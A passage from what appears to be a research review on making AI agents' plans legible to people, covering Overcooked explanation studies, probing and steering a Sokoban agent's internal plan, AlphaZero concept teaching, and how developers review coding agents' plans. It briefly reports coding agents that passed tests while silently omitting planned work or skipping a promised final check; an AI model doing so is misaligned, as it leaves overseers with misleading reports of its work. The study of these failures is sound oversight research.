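where *o* is the observation, *z* the subtask and *a* the move. In training, the worker gained a point for completing the subtask it received and lost one for doing something else, while the manager earned the usual 20 points per soup. The subtask is therefore part of the computation that produces the move. But the manager picks again at every step, and its next choice, *z*<sub>t+1</sub>, depends on the next observation and not on *z*<sub>t</sub>.

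In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' own experiment, people preferred HA2 to two other agents, and teams with HA2 scored at least 18 per cent higher. The experiment tested how well HA2 played, not whether showing people the subtasks would help them.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They used the original worker and trained a new manager for Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a central counter. An efficient team passes onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

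In a pilot with eight graduate students, the researchers displayed the manager's choice at every step. The choice often changed even while the agent was steadily carrying out a job, and the students found the stream of messages overwhelming. The researchers then limited the messages to four situations:

| Trigger | Example of the wording |
|---|---|
| The person is in the agent's way or close to its path | "Excuse me, I want to [subtask]" |
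| The subtask is essential to finishing a soup, such as adding the last onion | "I'll [subtask]" |
| The agent has moved a set distance since the last message | "I'm going to [subtask]" |
| The manager has switched to a new subtask | "Now I'll [subtask]" |

The system waited at least six seconds between messages. One group saw the messages for four seconds each in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and another heard a synthetic voice read them. A control group received no messages.

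The subtask named in each message was faithful, because the worker used that same choice to select its moves. The rest of the sentence came from a template. "I'll place onion in pot" suggests a plan for the next few seconds, but the manager had no such plan. The messages also didn't explain why the manager had picked a subtask, since the manager is an unreadable neural network.

### Scores, improvement and felt partnership

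The study had 38 participants, who each played four 80-second rounds:

| | No messages (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Speech (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Together, the two groups with messages averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than the control group. The difference, about half a soup per round, was not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

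People who received messages appeared to improve faster, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087). They may also have had more room to improve because they started with lower scores. If the average scores cover all four rounds, the improvement rates imply that the control group rose from about 118 to 132 points, the text group from 101 to 125, and the speech group from 99 to 133. Perhaps the spoken messages distracted people at first and then helped them learn how the agent behaved, or perhaps the groups happened to differ from the start.

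The study was too small to be conclusive. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations or more between messages and no messages, but the differences it found were between 0.5 and 0.6. By the usual calculation, reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore describe the work as exploratory. Their participants were also experienced players, who rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so the results may not apply to novices like those who benefited from status messages in Minecraft.

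The clearest result came from a questionnaire about the person's bond with the agent. People who heard the messages reported a significantly weaker bond than people who read them or received none. The text and control groups did not differ significantly. Because the researchers tested 13 scales, they required a p-value below 0.0038 to limit false positives, and the p-value for the bond was 0.003.

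This finding needs replication. Only ten people heard the messages, and the synthetic voice varied with their browser and operating system. In an earlier extended abstract on the same experiment, Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant effects on any of these ratings. They also gave the control group's improvement as 5.4 points per round instead of 4.6, so at least some of the results depend on how they analysed the data.

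Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until late in the session. One person noticed them only in the last round, which was also their best, and explained that they had been looking at the middle of the screen. The text group's results therefore partly reflect where the researchers had placed the bar.

### Current intentions and commitments

Some participants noticed that the agent didn't always do what the messages announced. One person in the text group complained that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". This player began to watch the agent's actions instead of relying on the messages.

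When "I'll place onion in pot" appeared, the manager had picked that subtask and the worker was acting on it. But the manager picked again at every step, and the game ran at ten steps a second, so the subtask could change a tenth of a second later. If the manager had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the same subtask at each step, the chance of keeping it for two seconds, or 20 steps, would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. A player crossing the kitchen to fetch a dish for that soup could not count on the onion arriving.

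The six-second gap between messages made the changes harder to follow. If the manager switched from an onion to a dish one second after a message, the player could not receive a correction for another five seconds, and the outdated text would stay on the screen for the first three.

An agent's current intention directs what it is doing now, while a commitment also restricts what it will do later. An agent committed to a subtask keeps working on it until the subtask is finished or there is good reason to stop, and gives notice if it stops early. HA2's messages accurately reported its current intentions, but they predicted its later actions poorly because nothing committed it to those intentions. Whether an agent is committed to what it reports also matters, over a longer timescale, for language-model agents that declare a plan before they start work.

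The Minecraft agent, by contrast, finished each action before choosing another. A player who saw the message "Chop Birch Wood" could therefore tell both what the agent was doing and what it would keep doing until the wood was gone. This may be one reason status messages helped novices in Minecraft, although the players and the pace of the game were also different.

Making HA2 keep to its subtasks could make it perform worse. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues let the manager choose a subtask at every step because it learned more efficiently and performed better that way. An agent that had to finish every subtask would keep carrying an onion to a pot that its partner had just filled. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest making the manager commit to its choices for longer. A compromise would be to let it drop a subtask only when that subtask has become impossible or pointless, and to tell the player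 immediately, much as people must notify each other under the Basic Compact.

Fernandes and Sardinha think that broken commitments also explain why people felt a weaker bond with the agent when it spoke. In their view, a voice makes the agent seem like a partner making promises, and a spoken promise is harder to overlook than a line of text. One person who heard the messages had expected to become more synchronised with the agent, but felt "blocked by the AI more with each successive run". A player in the control group wrote, "I think we became friends." The agent in that group could change plans without contradicting any message.

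The explanation fits these remarks, but people may also have disliked an artificial voice interrupting their game. The researchers rule out mental effort as the cause because workload ratings did not differ between text and speech. But the study had only 14 people in one group and 10 in the other, so it could easily have missed a difference. The researchers also didn't report how often the agent dropped an announced subtask. A better test would use the same voice with two managers, one that keeps to its subtasks and one that doesn't.

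Other participants wanted to influence the agent as well as hear from it. One said the agent cooperated, but real coordination was impossible partly because "I couldn't tell it to act differently". Another would have preferred "Get out the way" to "I'm trying to serve a plate", because they thought a blocked agent should tell the player how to help. HA2 observes where the player is standing but has no explicit model of what they are trying to do, so it has no basis for choosing such a request.

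### Forecasting an agent's moves from outside

A separate model can forecast an agent's actions without access to the agent's own computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a neural network to predict an Overcooked agent's next three moves. The network receives the last ten steps of the game, including both players' moves, and gives a probability for each possible move.

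To train the predictor, the researchers recorded the agent playing with a copy of itself and with other agents of varying skill. The predictor learned to give high probabilities to the moves the agent had made. During a game, the screen showed the predicted moves as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor, at the places the agent was likely to be.

The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, shown either the predictor's moves, random moves or no predictions. Everyone played with two agents in five kitchens. The predictor significantly improved scores in four kitchens, while random predictions did not help. In the fifth, the cooks could easily divide the work so that their paths hardly crossed, leaving little for predictions to improve.

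The predictions helped even though many were wrong. In games with people, 60 to 87 per cent of the predicted moves were correct, depending on the kitchen and the agent. If errors were independent, all three moves in a prediction would be correct only 22 to 65 per cent of the time. The three moves also covered only 0.6 seconds, because the game ran at five steps a second, but that may be enough for a player to see which side of a counter the agent is about to take and move out of the way.

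People who saw the predictor's forecasts of the agent's moves also rated their ability to predict its intentions more highly. Wang and colleagues treat this rating as a measure of situation awareness, but it may partly reflect confidence, as van de Merwe and colleagues suspected of self-ratings in other studies. Random forecasts did not raise the ratings, so the arrows alone can't explain the result. The higher scores are stronger evidence than the ratings, because players had to act on the forecasts to benefit from them.

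The predictor can forecast the agent's actions correctly without reflecting how the agent chooses them. It might learn that the agent usually turns left after picking up a dish, even if the agent's network chooses its route in some other way. This makes no difference to a player who only needs to step aside, but a pattern from old games may no longer hold if the kitchen changes or an engineer retrains the agent. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate a predictor to mislead people, and a player who sees only arrows would have little way to tell.

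The two Overcooked studies can't show whether an outside forecast is generally more useful than a faithful report. Wang and colleagues drew their predictions where the agent was about to move, while Fernandes and Sardinha put their text at the bottom of the screen and ran the game twice as fast. The predictions also gave different information from the text, showing the agent's route for the next half-second or so but not its goal. An engineer could combine the two methods by training a predictor to estimate how long HA2 will keep its current subtask. A player who saw that the agent was taking an onion to the pot, and had a 90 per cent chance of getting it there, could reasonably fetch a dish.

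## Reading a Sokoban agent's plan from its activations

Wang and colleagues' Overcooked predictor forecast an agent's moves from recordings of its play. An engineer with access to an agent's network can also look for a plan inside it. The most thorough studies of this kind use Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. These studies test whether a decoded plan matches the computation behind the agent's moves, but not whether an operator could use the plan.

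### The game and the agent

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to get every box onto a target but can only push boxes, not pull them. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable, which is why researchers often use the game to study planning.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next as memory. It learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. Even so, it plays very well, and it solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move. This behaviour suggests planning, though a large collection of rules of thumb might also produce it.

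The network's layout makes it unusually easy to inspect. The most studied version has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers in three rounds, called ticks, before each move. If the network stores information about what will happen on a square, that square's own numbers are the obvious place to look.

### Decoding two facts about each square

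Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two pieces of information that would be useful for planning:

- Agent approach direction is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- Box push direction is whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, which way the next such push will go.

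Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers ran it on 3,000 levels and labelled the squares afterwards. They then trained linear probes, which calculate a score for each value *k*:

*l*<sub>k</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub> · *g*

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is a list of 32 weights the probe learned for that value. The probe answers with the value that scores highest. For example, suppose a square had only two numbers, (1, 2), and the weights were (2, −1) for "right" and (0, 1) for "never". The scores would be 0 and 2, so the probe would answer "never".

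The probes are unlikely to be working out the solution themselves instead of finding it in the network, because each has only 160 adjustable numbers. Probes that Bush and colleagues trained on the board instead of the network's activations did far worse. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about a square in that square's activations.

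They measured the probes by their F1 score, averaged over the five values. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because if the agent will never push a box off 54 of the 64 squares, a probe that always answers "never" is right 84 per cent of the time.

### Drawing the plan and watching it change

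The researchers displayed the plan by drawing an arrow on every square for which the probe gave a direction. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had flaws, such as a missing arrow.

The arrows also changed before the agent moved. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. In one example, the arrows first traced a route that wouldn't work, then shifted to a longer one that would. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent's method resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem towards the middle.

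To test whether extra computation improved the plan, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan predicted the agent's eventual actions more accurately. An operator who read the decoded plan immediately would therefore see a plan that the agent was still refining.

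Even when nobody forces it to wait, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most of this circling gives the network time to improve its plan. The decoded plans were worse than usual when the circling began, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 at similar moments in other levels, and they improved faster while it lasted. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. A person watching only the agent's movements would be unlikely to guess this, because the agent loses points for each step and the circling looks like a fault.

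### Steering the agent

A probe may predict an agent's actions well by reading information that the agent doesn't use. Suppose a warehouse robot's network contains a number that tracks the time of day. If the battery usually runs low in the afternoon, and a low battery sends the robot to aisle 2, a probe could predict "aisle 2" from the time alone. The probe would fail if the battery ran low in the morning. To test whether the agent uses the information a probe reads, researchers can change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

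Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's weights for the value they wanted to the activations at a square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*<sub>k</sub>

In the two-number example, adding the weights for "right" changes (1, 2) to (3, 1). The score for "right" rises from 0 to 5 and the score for "never" falls from 2 to 1, so the probe now outputs "right".

They tested this on two types of handmade level. In one, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In the other, it could push the last box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short way in both. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short way and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added random weights of similar overall size:

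| Layer changed | Walking: probe weights | Walking: random weights | Pushing: probe weights | Pushing: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better than random ones, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the information. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded arrows also moved to the long route, as we would expect if the agent had formed a new plan.

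In the walking levels, random weights at the last layer had an average success rate of 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five attempts, so some sets of weights must have worked far better than others. Perhaps a strong disturbance on the short path is sometimes enough to keep the agent off it. The pushing levels provide a cleaner comparison at the last layer, because random weights rarely worked there. For each type, the researchers made the 200 levels by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

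### Harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most handmade levels of this kind don't require long-term planning. They trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on a standard set of hard levels, where greedy play fails. They also changed the activations more precisely, adding only as much of the probe's weights *p* as they needed to bring its score up to a chosen level α:

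*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *p* · *h*)

Here *h* is the original list of activations. In the two-number example, the score for "right" starts at 0, so reaching a score of 3 means adding three-fifths of the weights. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They then checked whether the agent's next action changed as intended:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Changes that worked, on average | Changes that worked, best case |
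|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's movement | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts a success if any of the alternative directions or choices works. For box pushes, this accounts for the fact that some directions would ruin the level, and the agent tended not to take those even after the change.

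The box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements up to 50 steps ahead, and changing the activations it read often changed the agent's actions. The probe for the next box also predicted fairly well, but changing the activations it read had little effect. It may have been reading something the agent doesn't use, like the time of day in the warehouse example.

The two teams' results conflict on how well the agent's own movement can be steered. Bush and colleagues could steer where the agent walked more reliably than where it pushed boxes, while Taufeeque and colleagues could hardly steer its walking at all. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one team counted complete solutions of easy levels and the other counted single actions in hard ones. The agents also differed in training length, which was 250 million steps for Bush and colleagues' agent and 2 billion for the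 other.

The teams also disagreed about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues saw signs that it evaluated routes and replaced bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues agreed that it had a plan and improved it, but they found no sign that it compared the values of several complete plans and chose the best. They said they had low confidence in this conclusion because they might have missed the comparison.

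### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) settled part of the disagreement in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by tracing the computation. They found that much of the plan was readable without a probe. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square. Each number belongs to a channel that covers the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. Twenty channels each represent box pushes in one direction. A high value for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Another ten channels represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions.

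The network builds a route from these channels in four steps:

1. It raises the values next to boxes and targets, which gives each route a start and an end.
2. Its weights copy a high value to the next square along, working forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
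4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network produced a route through the wall. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

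This account supports Bush and colleagues' description of a search from both ends. It also shows routes competing, although the network doesn't score complete plans as a conventional search program would. The groups are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three papers.

It may also explain the conflict over the agent's movements. The movement channels affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test on hard levels did not exclude moments when it was. Bush and colleagues' walking levels tested the agent on its way to the boxes, when those channels should matter most. The earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Directly changing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent when using the probe. For box pushes, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent.

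A failed intervention is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use a piece of information, because the probe may have identified the wrong part of the activations. A successful intervention is stronger evidence that it does, but the altered activations, like the blurred images behind saliency maps, may never occur in normal play. The case for this plan's faithfulness is unusually strong because the evidence from the wiring and the evidence from the interventions support each other.

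The agent normally pushes boxes along the shortest route because that route connects first, not because the agent compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, with two squares of each left to fill in, and it chose the longer one. An operator could therefore assume the shortest route when predicting the agent's moves in ordinary levels, but that rule wouldn't faithfully explain why the agent makes them.

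A map with one arrow per square would also leave out the later push when two boxes need to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores that push in separate long-term channels until the earlier one is over, but Bush and colleagues' definition of box push direction covers only the next push.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels or say what determines when the network switches between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. They found the same main structures in four more DRC networks, but other types of network may work differently. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in one other type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Researchers have also looked for plans inside language models, which are far larger.

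### Forecasting from the inside or by simulation

An engineer who only wants to know what an agent will do next could instead run a copy of it in a simulation. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared simulation with reading activations on four Sokoban agents. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan with an explicit model of the game. The other two were a DRC and IMPALA, which shows no sign of planning.

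For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to forecast its next five actions from the current board and the action it had just chosen. A forecast was correct only if all five actions were right. With 50,000 recorded steps as training data, forecasts for MuZero were correct 40 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent when the network also received MuZero's plan. If errors were independent, accuracy for each action would have risen from about 83 to 97 per cent. MuZero replans at every step and could have departed from its earlier plan, but evidently it seldom did so within five steps.

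Access to the activations of the DRC and IMPALA improved the forecaster's predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the DRC's activations helped because they contained a plan or because they described the board in a more convenient form. The improvement for IMPALA makes it plausible that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the effect. The forecaster also had to learn what the activations meant from recorded play, whereas a probe like the ones Bush and colleagues built is designed to detect a particular fact about each square.

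Simulation worked even better than MuZero's plans, as long as the simulated game was accurate. The researchers then made accurate simulation difficult by using a smaller model of the game, making a quarter of the agent's actions fail at random, or displaying the agent slightly away from its true position. Forecasts from simulation generally lost more accuracy than forecasts from explicit plans. A poor simulation can put the agent in situations absent from its training, where it may behave oddly.

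The best source of information also depended on the question. The researchers coloured a random empty square blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Activations from the DRC and IMPALA did not help answer this, probably because the colour did not affect the reward and encoding it would not have improved the networks' performance. An accurate simulation answered it very well. An operator who wants to know whether a robot will cross a newly painted line could face the same difficulty if the robot's network does not encode the line.

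### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Bush and colleagues could guess what to look for because Sokoban has obvious building blocks. Familiar human concepts may be a poorer guide to other networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) decoded concepts such as control of the centre from a chess-playing network of grandmaster strength. Their accuracy was as high as 85 per cent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

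Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the network instead of a list of human concepts. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, *z*<sup>+</sup>, with those along a worse one, *z*<sup>−</sup>. They then looked for a vector *v* that told the two apart at every move *t*, using as few of the network's numbers as possible:

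minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t*

Each vector represents a candidate concept, and positions that fit it serve as examples. To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers trained earlier, weaker versions of AlphaZero on these examples and tested them on new positions. They also removed concepts that activations from human games could explain just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

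Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A correct answer was the move that AlphaZero preferred:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
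| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. So people can get better at finding a network's moves in new positions after studying examples chosen from its activations, even when no one explains the idea in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness in front of the opposing king that later justified giving up its queen. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural developing move.

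The study can't show that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, and that puzzle difficulty varied. A comparison group that studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped separate these explanations, but all four grandmasters saw concept examples. The researchers did make that comparison with weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept examples than from ordinary positions. The grandmasters also had plenty of time for each puzzle and were trying to find a good move, while an operator has to anticipate an agent as it acts.

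### Decoded plans in joint work

None of the Sokoban studies showed decoded plans to people working with the agent. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that did this with any agent, though a single search could easily have missed one.

Such an experiment could use a shared game like Overcooked. One group would see a plan decoded from the agent's network, and another would see forecasts from an outside predictor. The researchers could change the kitchen so that patterns from old games no longer held, and compare how well each group anticipated the agent. They would also have to decide when to show the decoded plan. If it appeared at the first tick, players might act on a route the network was about to erase, but waiting for the plan to settle would leave them less time to respond.

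## Reviewing the plans and choices of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it use tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file, run a command or search for flights. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and reports back. Because the model works in language, it can also write out a plan before it starts, which people can read without decoding the model's activations.

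Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent changes code only after the developer approves its plan. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how this works in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. If a developer asks for a new part of a user interface, the agent reads related files to find where the new part belongs, then runs commands to trace how data reaches it. The agent then writes a plan that lists the files it intends to change and how it will change them. The developer can approve the plan, ask for a revision or, in some tools, edit the text.

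A developer can use an approved plan to predict what the agent will do. The plan also becomes part of the agent's instructions, so it influences the agent's actions, but it does not fix them because the model still chooses each tool call as it carries out the plan.

### Plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. The study gave 248 people an agent that helped with six everyday tasks. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than today's agents use, and its tools were simulated, so no real money moved. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of sub-steps. The software then turned each top-level step into one action.

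Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

Three of the six plans had flaws. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan's first step was to log in to the account, and its second was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with detailed sub-steps for both trades. The software allowed only one action per top-level step, as a tutorial had explained, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan looks complete despite this flaw, and the user had to split the second step in two to fix it.

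The table shows how many people trusted each unedited plan, calculated from the scores of the two groups that couldn't edit it. The last four columns show how often each group got a correct outcome:

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | No involvement | Edited the plan | Supervised the run | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
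| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 96% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 85% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans just as often as the sound ones, about 87 per cent of the time. He et al. think the flawed plans misled people because they seemed plausible: they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant made few changes to the plans because "they looked fine".

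The trust scores somewhat understate how well people judged the plans. The credit card plan lacked a step, but it still produced a correct outcome in 78 per cent of the fully automatic runs, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency plan is a clearer test of their judgement, because it never worked unless someone edited it.

The trip plan had the opposite problem. The researchers rated it as sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across the study, about a third of the runs that started from a high-quality plan ended in a wrong outcome, so even a reviewer who judged every plan correctly could not have reliably predicted the results.

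Letting people edit the plans did not reliably help. It improved the currency plan a little, but people damaged plans that had been fine, and the alarms were set correctly significantly less often. Supervising the run helped more consistently, although the improvement was significant only for the trip, where people could reject the wrong itinerary. Being involved also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence.

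The currency plan's flaw was hard to see because it lay in how the software converted text into actions. A user who noticed the missing sale during the run could no longer add a step. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user edits the plan. Here, the user would have seen a single purchase of euros next to a step that described two trades.

### How developers review plans

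Professional developers often review plans only lightly. Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 software practitioners, and six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the code later. One said reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

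Skimming a plan can be sensible if the operator checks the result carefully. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Skimming the code because the plan looked right is riskier. One practitioner barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan, but another had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out.

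Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully people read plans. Engineers using HULA, a coding system that requires them to approve a plan before it writes code, approved 82 per cent of the plans it generated. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may not have looked closely.

A careful reader can also miss a problem because the plan doesn't show what it depends on. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

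### Structured plans for coding agents

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a code editor extension, to direct developers' attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. It instructs the agent to list its assumptions and state the basis for each: evidence in the code, a named outside source, a test it will run later, or nothing. The plan also shows important decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected, and criteria for judging whether each phase has succeeded. Waypoint hides the details until the developer opens them. Developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, or add a criterion.

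Sixteen developers each planned two features for an unfamiliar open-source bookmark manager. One feature was a trash folder that let users restore bookmarks, and the other let users arrange a list by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the native plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They stopped planning when they thought the agent could carry out the plan reliably on its own.

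Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the native plan modes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Developers asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition, but they raised more points with Waypoint:

| What the developer did | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
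| Corrected or added required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Asked for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Asked for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Restricted how the agent would write the code | 6 | 7 |
| Asked for changes to the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Managed the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorsed part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

With Waypoint, 42 per cent of the points developers raised concerned tests and required behaviour, compared with 24 per cent in the native plan modes. Developers therefore focused more on what the software should do. Waypoint may have prompted some of this by displaying a list of criteria, which is an obvious place to ask for another test. Review also remained uneven, and developers raised no points in seven of the 32 sessions.

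Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. Fifteen of the 16 also said that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. Yet their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. The quiz was a weak test because it had only three questions, two of which were about the existing code rather than the plan.

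It is hard to tell whether the extra willingness was justified. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, as did the results of 16 runs without a plan. The developers probably had no seriously bad plan to reject, whereas the students in the IMPACT experiments faced three such plans in every eight missions. Waypoint might also make people more willing to approve bad plans, but this study couldn't have detected that.

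The tests also missed some failures. One agent working from a native plan passed every test even though it had stopped after the server code and left out the planned changes to the web and mobile apps. Felder and colleagues therefore traced 51 requests that developers had added to the accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the native plans. One developer, for example, had the agent add to its plan a final check of the finished work against every requirement, but the agent never ran the check.

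These figures are descriptive and do not come from a controlled comparison. The two sets of requests were different, and six of the seven requests that agents missed in native plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each criterion and record the evidence as it works, so those instructions may explain the better results more than the developers' review does. Other researchers have measured how closely agents follow plans across thousands of runs.

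### Choices that nobody asked about

An agent can follow an approved plan exactly and still make a choice that its user would have made differently. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's answer against the website and tells it to buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The agent had answered the question correctly, but the teacher didn't know that residency affected the price.

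A complex task may contain too many such choices for the agent to stop and ask about each one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish and then showing the user what the agent would have found if it had chosen differently. They call this display an Agentic Path Map.

In one study, 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts each considered two research questions. One was whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Analysts can reasonably answer such questions in several ways, for example by using different statistical models or adjusting for different factors. Depending on these choices, the results for both questions ranged from negative to positive.

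For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses in a grid that showed which choices had led to which result. They gave an estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

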